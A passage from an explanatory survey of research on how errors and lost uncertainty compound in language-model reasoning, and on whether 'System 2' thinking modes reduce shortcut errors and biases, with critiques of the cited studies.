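Even if a model starts with a sensible estimate of its chance of being right, it may lose track of that estimate as it goes on. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone asks a model for the deadline for filing a tax return online. The model gives a 50% chance that the person lives in the United Kingdom, where the deadline is 31 January, and a 50% chance that they live in the United States, where it is 15 April. It assumes the United Kingdom, answers "31 January" and reports 95% confidence. That figure is appropriate only if the assumption is true. The overall probability it should report is

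P(right) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 47.5%

The last term is zero because 31 January is the wrong date for an American. If an answer had a 20% chance of being right even when the assumption was false, the total would be 57.5%. If the answer required two such assumptions to be true, each with a 50% chance, the total would be about 24%.

Confidence measures can lose an early doubt in the same way. RCC, the running average that Gani and colleagues used, rises from 0.5 to 0.96 after five steps that each score 1. But if the answer depends on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, five faultless steps after it don't make that assumption more likely to be true.

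Software that links several requests to a model can also lose the model's uncertainty between steps. Wan and colleagues built InfoQA, a system that answers complicated questions one part at a time. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the only models tested, it did better than methods that answered the whole question at once. One example question involves a film directed by "the person who wrote 'Dune'". Once the model has identified the writer, InfoQA puts "Frank Herbert" into the question and deletes the reasoning that led to the name. The rewritten question presents the name as a fact, with no record of how sure the model was.

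A wrong assumption can also push several later estimates in the same direction. In a second invented example, a model estimates a town's yearly spending on takeaway coffee by multiplying four numbers: the population, the share of people who buy coffee, the cups each buyer gets in a year and the price of a cup. Each number is either double or half its true value. If the two errors are equally likely and each number's error is independent of the others, there are 16 equally likely combinations.

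| Estimates that are too high | Combinations | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the four | 6 of 16 | None |
| One or three | 8 of 16 | Factor of 4 |
| None or all four | 2 of 16 | Factor of 16 |

The errors cancel completely 37.5% of the time and reach a factor of 16 only 12.5% of the time. But if the model has confused the town with a larger, richer one of the same name, all four estimates may be twice too high, which would make the total 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times too high every time. Checking the multiplication would not reveal the problem.

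### Shortcuts in the early steps

An early mistake can affect more steps than a late one, so it matters whether models rely on shortcuts most at the start. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First Heuristic Then Rational* using GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 13B, all of which are now old.

Each problem listed facts about how many apples people had, such as "Walter has two more apples than Peggy", and asked for one person's total. Some facts were irrelevant. If the question was about Judy, for example, the model might use a fact about Judy's mother because it also contained the name Judy. Each solution took five steps. The researchers gave the model the correct working up to each step they examined, then recorded whether it next used the fact it needed or a misleading, irrelevant one.

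The models chose the irrelevant fact more often when more steps remained, and usually more often than by chance. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead, so they rely on surface cues when the answer is many steps away.

Another possible explanation is that the model's choices improved because it had more correct working to imitate. Every problem had five steps, so a model with fewer steps left had also seen more correct ones. Testing problems of different lengths would distinguish these explanations.

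Choosing an irrelevant fact also wasted a step but didn't necessarily make the answer wrong, since the model could still use the right facts afterwards. The experiment therefore shows when these models were easiest to distract, but not how much harm an early distraction did.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measure this harm more directly in *Omanic*. They compiled 967 questions that each combine four simpler ones. To answer one, a model must identify who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), the number of three-person committees that a group of seven can form (35), and the party founded in that country 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). The researchers tested models on each step twice, once with the correct earlier answers and once with the models' own.

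Without written reasoning, the models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they worked from their own earlier answers, 4.7 percentage points more than when they had the correct ones. Most of the errors at that step would have occurred anyway, because it was harder than the others. Written reasoning reduced errors at every step, but the same pattern remained.

The 4.7 points are fewer than the simple formula suggests. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each of the first three steps correctly 85% to 91% of the time, so if their errors were independent, 30% to 37% of the chains would contain a mistake before the fourth step. The multiple-choice format probably helped the models recover. All four options in the *Candida* question are parties in Ireland, so a model that had named the wrong country could still pick the right party.

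Written reasoning raised accuracy on the full questions by 21.9 points when models could correctly answer all four factual parts separately, but it made almost no difference when they got three of the parts wrong.

### Passing an error on

A wrong value can spread even if the model makes no further mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time with thinking mode off. Each reply had to start with the number of records so far. In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never miscounted.

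Serval then repeated the runs and, at around step 100, added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number, and the count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model could in principle have recounted the records, which were all still in its context. When a reminder of the correct count came before every new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, so this result shows that the model would use a correction it was given but doesn't show whether it could find one itself.

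A model may also make false claims to support an earlier mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this by putting 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were hard to answer without working through them step by step: whether a number is prime, whether a state ever had a senator who attended a particular university, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards.

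Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucinations" for false claims that a language model makes to stay consistent with an earlier mistake. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

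These percentages may overstate how well the models recognised their errors. The correct reply to every check was in effect "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also score well. Running the same checks on true claims would show how much this matters.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions, but error rates were still up to 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims. A mistake in an early reasoning step could have the same effect as a wrong "Yes" or "No" at the start.

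More recent models can also go wrong by mistaking a question for a familiar one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. In the changed version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

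The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, where they often reused reasoning from the original solution. They did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example to one about fans of three football teams, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle seems to have caused at least some of the failures.

### Making new mistakes after old ones

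Serval's model carried a wrong number forward but still added 1 correctly at each step. Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning, in which past mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

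All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the simple formula, a model with 95.5% accuracy on each turn would get through 15 turns without a mistake half the time. Qwen3-32B was more accurate than that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

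To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the artificial replies contained no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Larger models lost less accuracy over long contexts, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

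Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text. If the text so far contains many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so making models larger probably wouldn't solve the problem.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that the software removed old reasoning traces, so the models worked on each turn afresh. The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their traces. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

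Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run. It matters when a task tolerates some errors or lets the model repair them. In the earlier repair example, the work was correct 91% of the time. If past mistakes raised the chance of a new error from 1% to 5% per step, that figure would fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 67%.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context made models more accurate without further training, and shorter histories helped more. This works for a running total because each step needs only the latest total and the new word, but it would fail on a task that depends on information from the removed turns.

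Telling models to check their earlier totals helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but checking used up their context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in AI agent failures that others had already annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

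### Early answers in conversations

In a conversation, an assumption may be reasonable when the model makes it but prove wrong when the user adds information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one instruction, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. A model that answers at this point will probably answer three hours. But another piece adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

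The 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in parts than when they received it all at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

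On coding and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This suggests that answering early lowers scores, but the models chose when to answer, so the conversations may also have differed in other ways.

GPT-4o scored 90.9 across four tasks when it received all the information in one message. It scored only 76.6 when the information arrived gradually and a final message then repeated all of it. The latest message contained every fact both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

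Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, attribute part of this harm to the model's own earlier replies. They ran Qwen2.5-7B in conversations that revealed the instruction gradually, while a slowly updated copy of the model computed the probability of each reply without the earlier ones. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Accuracy in gradual conversations rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on each type of complete instruction changed by no more than 2.3 points. For final answers, the copy was also given the complete instruction, so the improvement may not come entirely from ignoring earlier replies.

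*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that early assumptions and tentative answers are not simply errors. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, but a real user who read "three hours, if none of them melt" could correct it immediately. The paper reports that rewriting the users' input to make their intentions clearer recovered much of the lost performance. The criticism is fair when the 39% figure is used as an estimate for real conversations, but it doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because the final message in that test gave the model all the information a correction would have contained.

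### When errors grow and when they fade

The effect of an early error depends on how sensitive later steps are to it. If each step depends only on the one before and passes on half of any error, less than 2% of the error remains after six steps. If each step instead increases the error by 50%, the error is about 11 times as large after six steps.

A language model reads all of its earlier steps, so an error can reach a later step by several routes. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, add up these routes. Let s(i, t) be the largest effect that a small error at step i can have directly on step t, relative to the size of the error. The total amplification is

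ρ(i, t) = s(i, t) + Σ s(k, t) × ρ(i, k)

where the sum covers every step k between i and t. Suppose every direct effect is 0.5. The amplification of an error at step 1 is then 0.5 at step 2. At step 3 it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and at step 4 it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. The error can therefore grow even though each step passes on only half of it by any direct route.

The theoretical limit on this extra error describes a worst case, because errors that arrive by different routes may partly cancel. Li and colleagues tested it on models with one to two billion parameters, fine-tuned to solve graph problems such as finding the shortest path. The extra error from working with the model's own earlier steps grew over as many as six steps, and so did the limit. But the limit was about 8 times the actual extra error for the Qwen model and at least 100,000 times for the Llama and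 Gemma models, so it is more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting error rates.

The researchers also trained models with low-precision weights on shortened reasoning. This cut the amplification to between a third and an eighth of its level under other methods and improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. But the shortest reasoning wasn't always best, because leaving out steps made the remaining ones harder to get right.

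### How long a task models can now complete

In 2025, reasoning models still failed at easy tasks when the tasks were long enough. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often certain words appeared in a text. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on short paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer texts. The longer texts required more counting and more reading, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline came from accumulated errors.

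Models released in the same year differed widely in how many steps they could complete. In a version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six.

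Current models can complete much longer tasks than earlier ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The newer tasks are harder, so the comparison is approximate.

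If an hour of work always contained the same number of steps, the simple formula would imply that the error rate per step had fallen to about 1/27 of its earlier level. The models may instead have become better at repairing their mistakes. When an agent runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug, the task still counts as a failure under the formula.

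## Experiments comparing quick and deliberate answering

Written reasoning let models add much longer lists of numbers, a task that requires getting many easy steps right. Shortcuts cause a different kind of error, because a model can go wrong before it takes any steps. If a reasoning trace works like slow, deliberate thinking in people, as the "System 2" label suggests, it should reduce these errors too.

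Researchers have compared quick and deliberate answering in three ways. Some run one model with and without written reasoning. Some compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model, usually from the same family. Others compare copies of a model trained on either intuitive or deliberate example answers. Discussions of "System 2" in language models often fail to distinguish these methods, but only the first keeps the model's parameters fixed. Reasoning training can also change how readily a model abstains, and example answers may teach a writing style instead of a way to solve problems.

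### Reflection problems

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 150 new versions of these problems, which the models could not have seen in training. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 subtracted 40 from 200 and answered $160.

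GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of the problems and the right one to 5.3%. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of right answers to 18%, but 70.7% were still the tempting ones. The researchers also asked 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. An added instruction raised the share of right answers to these questions from 26% to 58%. But the instruction was to check for untrue assumptions, so it revealed the kind of error in the questions as well as asking for more thought.

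GPT-3 correctly answered every direct question about the facts it needed, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its errors on the questions with false assumptions. Giving it solved examples helped much more than asking it for steps. With 45 examples, it answered 77.5% of all 200 items correctly.

Without any such help, ChatGPT was right on 79.5% of the 200 items and GPT-4 on 97%. Their training differed from GPT-3's, so written reasoning alone can't explain these gains. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that advanced models did better than people on the reflection test. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) both report that newer models can also solve more problems without written steps.

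### Turning reasoning on and off

Many recent models let users turn thinking on or off, which makes it easy to compare quick and deliberate answering within one model. The effect depends on the task. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on using software tools under complicated constraints, and most did better with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. When a search failed with thinking off, Opus 4.6 adjusted the search settings and found the answer. With thinking on, it changed several settings at once in every attempt, ended up with wrong combinations and never found the answer.

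On some tasks, thinking before answering does not reduce the main error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much different sources influenced Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Sources with implausible methods had almost no influence. Sources with impossible statistics had about as much influence as those with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. A longer reasoning trace gives a model room to check a statistic but does not ensure that it will.

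Thinking can also lower accuracy, though usually only slightly. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3.5 on real-world persuasion. On questions about what people believed, thinking lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points at every size. On questions about their intentions, it lowered the 35-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 73.75% to 66.5%. Thinking was most useful for recognising emotions. According to the paper, people often leave emotions implicit but state their beliefs openly, so extra reasoning about beliefs only complicates a simple question.

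Work on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think, leads to nearly the opposite explanation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) concludes that slow thinking hurts performance on very complex questions. On two easier test sets, more reasoning effort made no significant difference. Neither explanation predicts well where thinking will help on a new task.

Deliberation can also change an answer without making it clearly better or worse. If a breeder writes that some of the puppies have had their vaccinations, most people will conclude that not all of them have. Logically, "some" is still true if all of them have. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking pushes reasoning models towards this literal reading. That helps in a logic exercise but is probably a mistake when reading the breeder's email.

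### Biases that survive deliberation

The prediction from dual-process theory gets its most direct test from Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. The study used 30 management scenarios covering six biases known from people. One was anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with the manipulation, and the model answered both ten times by choosing a point on a scale. The bias score is

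s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as people's answers. If an anchor moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. The average anchoring score across the seven models was also 0.16.

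Kraishan compared GPT-5.1 with thinking turned off and on. The average size of its shifts, ignoring direction, was 0.243 with thinking off and 0.299 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no reliable change as it thought more, and anchoring did not decline in any model.

The amount of thinking was small, however. Claude averaged only 620 tokens when it could use 8,192, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more, but they often exceeded their limit and kept thinking even when asked not to. Kraishan found this by recording the tokens each model actually used. Reporting only the requested limits would have misrepresented how much the models deliberated.

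The combined bias score also has a flaw. Kraishan counts every shift between the two versions of a scenario as bias because both versions are meant to contain the same relevant information. The largest shift, on loss aversion, was in the opposite direction to the human bias (−0.586), and Kraishan suggests that it is what someone maximising expected gain would choose. But such a person would give the same answer to two equivalent versions and score zero. If the versions call for different answers, part of the measured bias is sound reasoning, and a model that reasoned better would get a higher bias score. The anchoring result avoids this problem because an arbitrary number should never change the estimate.

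An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of extra thinking. But the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not statistically significant.

### What else the switch changes

A model with thinking switched off may still reason in its ordinary answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore compared several ways of preventing this, from politely asking the model not to explain to writing its answer for it up to the final result. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained models to work with thinking on or off. Even the version that separated the modes better averaged 942 tokens with thinking off, long enough to include plenty of reasoning. Such comparisons can understate what written reasoning contributes, because both conditions contain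 some.

Comparing a model with thinking on and off may also overstate the benefit of thinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 models with thinking off were clearly less accurate on questions with numerical answers than the older Qwen2.5 models, which never had a thinking mode. Learning to think at length may have made Qwen3's quick answers worse. If so, part of the gain from turning thinking on only makes up for that loss.

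The switch can also change the hidden text around the user's question. *Entertain, then Cancel* kept that text fixed and stopped the thinking at limits between 64 and 2,048 tokens. Because this cuts thoughts off midway, the study also sorted uninterrupted answers to the same item by length.

A common claim is that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this pattern from several studies. But models tend to write more about problems they find hard, so long traces would end in wrong answers more often even if length did no harm. Controlling for problem difficulty therefore matters when testing this claim.

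*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows one way longer reasoning could do harm. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few answers to a factual question and abstained because it was unsure. With more effort, it recalled or made up details that supported its first guess, went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" in its trace, and gave a wrong answer. This is consistent with the finding that longer reasoning can raise confidence in answers that stay wrong.

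### Ordinary models and reasoning models

Comparing two models is easier than controlling one model's thinking, but the result is harder to interpret. In Kraishan's study, the average size of the shifts was 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. For Qwen3, the averages were 0.301 for the thinking version and 0.287 for the ordinary one. Neither difference was reliable. Developers had trained the models in each pair differently, so even a large difference would not have shown that thinking caused it.

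*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task with rules to follow and let them reflect on and revise their attempts. Models marketed for reasoning had no advantage. In comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary models were better than reasoning models at abstaining on unanswerable questions. So reasoning models' gains in maths and programming don't automatically carry over to noticing problems in a question or in their own drafts.

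### Training on intuitive and deliberate answers

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari and colleagues tried to train language models in the two styles of thinking. Their 2,000 questions covered ten biases and shortcuts, including anchoring, overconfidence and following the crowd. Each question had an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. For example, one question was whether a fasting diet works. The intuitive answer was that it obviously does, since celebrities swear by it, while the deliberate answer was that it depends on scientific evidence, the person's health and whether they can keep it up.

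An expert wrote one example for each category, GPT-4o generated the rest, and the expert reviewed and edited about a fifth of the answers. The deliberate answers were much longer at first, which could have spoiled the experiment by teaching a model only to write more or less. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the answers to similar lengths, averaging 82 tokens for the intuitive ones and 84 for the deliberate ones.

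The researchers then used preference training on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They marked the deliberate answer in each pair as preferred for System 2 training, and the intuitive answer for System 1 training. They used DPO, which measures changes against a copy of the original model, and SimPO, which needs no such copy.

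They tested the trained models on ten benchmarks: six on arithmetic, two on manipulating symbols and two on common sense. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3-8B on five of them.

| Benchmark | Original | System 2, DPO | System 2, SimPO | System 1, DPO | System 1, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 87.4 |
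| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.4 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 60.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 67.7 |

System 2 training raised accuracy on AddSub by more than seven points with both methods, although the training questions were about diets and job interviews, not arithmetic. It made little difference on GSM8K, whose problems take more steps. System 1 training lowered accuracy on all three arithmetic sets in the table.

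The commonsense results are much weaker evidence for a trade-off. System 1 training with DPO raised accuracy by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA (about 17 more right answers out of roughly 1,200) and by 0.7 points on StrategyQA (about 15 more out of roughly 2,300). These gains are small enough that chance could explain them.

The loss on StrategyQA after System 2 training depended on the training method. Llama lost 6.7 points with DPO and 0.2 with SimPO, while Mistral lost 8.6 with DPO and 1.7 with SimPO. Both methods used the same pairs of answers, so learning from deliberate answers can't by itself explain the larger losses.

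Some of Mistral's other published gains don't match the published accuracies. On AddSub, the stated gain from System 2 training with DPO is 6.8 points, but the accuracies before and after training give a gain of only 1.5. On CommonsenseQA, the small gain from System 1 training disappears when it is calculated from the original accuracy printed in the table. The figure that would produce the gain appears in the column for SVAMP, an arithmetic dataset, so the two figures may have been swapped.

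Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven versions of Llama on different mixtures of quick and deliberate answers. As the share of deliberate answers grew, accuracy rose steadily in arithmetic and fell steadily in common sense, with no sudden switch from one style to the other.

### Three signs of uncertainty

The same study measured the trained models' uncertainty in three ways. One was the average log-probability of the tokens in their reasoning. It was lower after System 2 training than after System 1 training on all three kinds of task, meaning the model gave less probability to the words it wrote.

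The researchers also counted hedges, using a fixed list with words such as "might" and "possibly". System 2 models used more of them when answering arithmetic and commonsense questions.

The remaining measure used another language model, Phi-4, to judge whether the first 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 sentences of a response already gave a definite answer. On commonsense questions, System 1 models gave more definite answers than System 2 models from the third sentence on. The other tasks showed no such effect, and in arithmetic System 2 models gave slightly more definite answers at some points.

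Ziabari and colleagues suggest that greater uncertainty lets System 2 models explore more lines of reasoning, which would explain why they do better at arithmetic. That is possible, but they didn't test it. They compared averages for groups of tasks and did not report whether answers with more hedges were right more often. System 2 training also increased hedging on commonsense questions, but the System 2 model trained with DPO was less accurate on StrategyQA, a commonsense benchmark.

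The judge that decided whether answers were definite was also not neutral. It was instructed to reject any answer that explored several perspectives, as the deliberate training answers did. It also received six solved examples drawn from the same biases as the training set. The result shows that the models learned to write like their training examples on commonsense questions, but it is weaker evidence of whether they had settled on an answer.

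### A style of writing or a way of reasoning

The paired answers may have taught the models how careful or confident people sound. Many of the intuitive answers are bad arguments, not quick ways to reach a correct answer. Praising a diet because celebrities follow it, for example, is a bad argument however long someone takes to think of it. A model can also learn to mention "individual health factors" without weighing any.

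A careful style could still improve arithmetic if it leads a model to write out more steps. The System 1 models used fewer tokens than the System 2 models when tested, although both sets were trained on answers of equal length. The original Llama already wrote out its working without being asked, and a prompt to think step by step hardly changed its scores. The experiment therefore compared somewhat more elaborate answers with somewhat terser ones, not reasoning with no reasoning.

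Style could also explain the loss on StrategyQA. The paper that introduced this set takes its title from a typical question, whether Aristotle used a laptop. Answering it requires at least two facts, when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, so it is surprising that intuitive answering did better. The test had two stages. The model first wrote a free answer, and a second prompt then made it finish the sentence "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is". A model that had learned to weigh both sides might reach the second stage without having chosen an answer, and would then have to guess.

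To separate the two explanations, researchers would need sets of training answers that differ in only one respect. One set could contain full reasoning without hedges, and another could contain hedges without reasoning. If only the reasoning improved arithmetic and only the hedges lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, the label "System 2" would cover two unrelated effects.

The training set also has weaknesses. In the published list of the expert's ten examples, the same question about a seafood restaurant is the example for the availability heuristic, confirmation bias and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long a job will take). If this isn't a printing error, GPT-4o generated three of the training set's ten categories from one example that fits at least one of them badly. Both models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

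### Doubt in people who answer wrongly

Psychologists have a better-controlled way to test whether quick, wrong answers come with doubt. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students problems like this one. A psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men, and picks one at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes loud music and beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? The description suggests a man, but the group sizes suggest a woman. In the control version, the group sizes are reversed, so both suggest a man.

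The students got 20% of the conflicting problems right and 95% of the control problems. They rated their confidence after each answer, and it was about 10 percentage points lower on the conflicting problems. The difference was the same when the researchers counted only the conflicting problems the students got wrong. Students who were misled by the description seem to have sensed that something was wrong. The finding was the same when the researchers used only the first problem each student saw, so practice with the two versions doesn't explain it.

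A second experiment with 147 students and a different kind of problem produced the same drop of about 10 points. In a third, the drop was 10 points for sixteen-year-olds but only 4 for thirteen-year-olds. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) extended the finding to the bat-and-ball problem, where people who answered ten cents were less confident than people who solved a version without the tempting wrong answer.

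The students rarely voice their doubt. When people think aloud about problems like Jo's and get them wrong, they hardly ever mention the group sizes. Language models often do the reverse, writing down the missing fact in their reasoning traces and then giving a definite answer.

A drop in confidence can still leave people fairly confident. Sixteen-year-olds who answered their first problem of this kind wrongly were 67% confident on average, compared with 82% for those given the control version. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* likewise treats people who fall for reflection problems as overconfident.

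The effect isn't universal either. In *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026), fewer people showed it as the problems became more complex, and people who showed it on one kind of problem often didn't on another. According to *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, it is also less reliable in formal arguments, where some studies have found it reversed. De Neys and colleagues accept that people might just be weighing two considerations, in which case they would be less confident when the two were closely matched, even if they hadn't detected an error.

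### The nearest tests for models

Nobody seems to have published the same test for language models. It would need pairs of problems, with the shortcut giving the wrong answer in one version and the right answer in the other, and a measure of the model's confidence in each answer. Researchers could then compare the model's confidence when it gets the first version wrong with its confidence when it gets the second version right.

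Several studies cover parts of this comparison. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) examined how believable content affects reasoning and found parallels between models and people in both accuracy and confidence. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions paired with statements that didn't fit the questions. When asked in a separate request, the models often recognised that a statement didn't apply. They still chose the wrong answer it suggested on 20% of those items, compared with 66% of the items where they misjudged the statement. Because the models made these judgments separately, it is unclear whether they recognised the mismatch while answering.

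People also take longer on problems where intuition and logic conflict, and the length of a model's reasoning trace is a rough equivalent of response time. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for text length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites evidence that reasoning models use more tokens on information that goes against common associations. But a longer trace may only mean that an item is hard, so it is weaker evidence of doubt than a confidence rating.

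*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conflict between competing answers inside a model can affect what the model does. The study measured conflict by how evenly matched two answers were in the model's activations. When instructed to give the user priority, the model adopted the user's suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases.

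*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a way to connect such measurements with the human experiments. It proposes that people feel conflict when several next steps are about equally likely, as when a language model spreads its probability over several tokens. If so, a model that gives the tempting wrong answer should assign a similar probability to the correct one.

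The distance study of the car-wash question provides a rough check, although Li and colleagues didn't design it for this purpose. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave walking a probability of 99.98% for fetching coffee, where walking is right, and 99.3% for the car wash, where it is wrong. People are also less confident in their wrong answers, but the model's drop was less than one percentage point, compared with about 10 for the students.

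Those probabilities come from forcing the model to choose the next word, whereas the students rated their confidence after answering. Asking models to state their confidence on CORE-100, which already consists of such pairs, would be a closer match.

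## How scoring and training reward a definite answer

Models often detect that a question lacks a needed fact, and many can use their confidence to decide whether to answer when a prompt clearly offers the option to abstain. By default, however, they tend to give a definite answer. One explanation is that developers test and train them in ways that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

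### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

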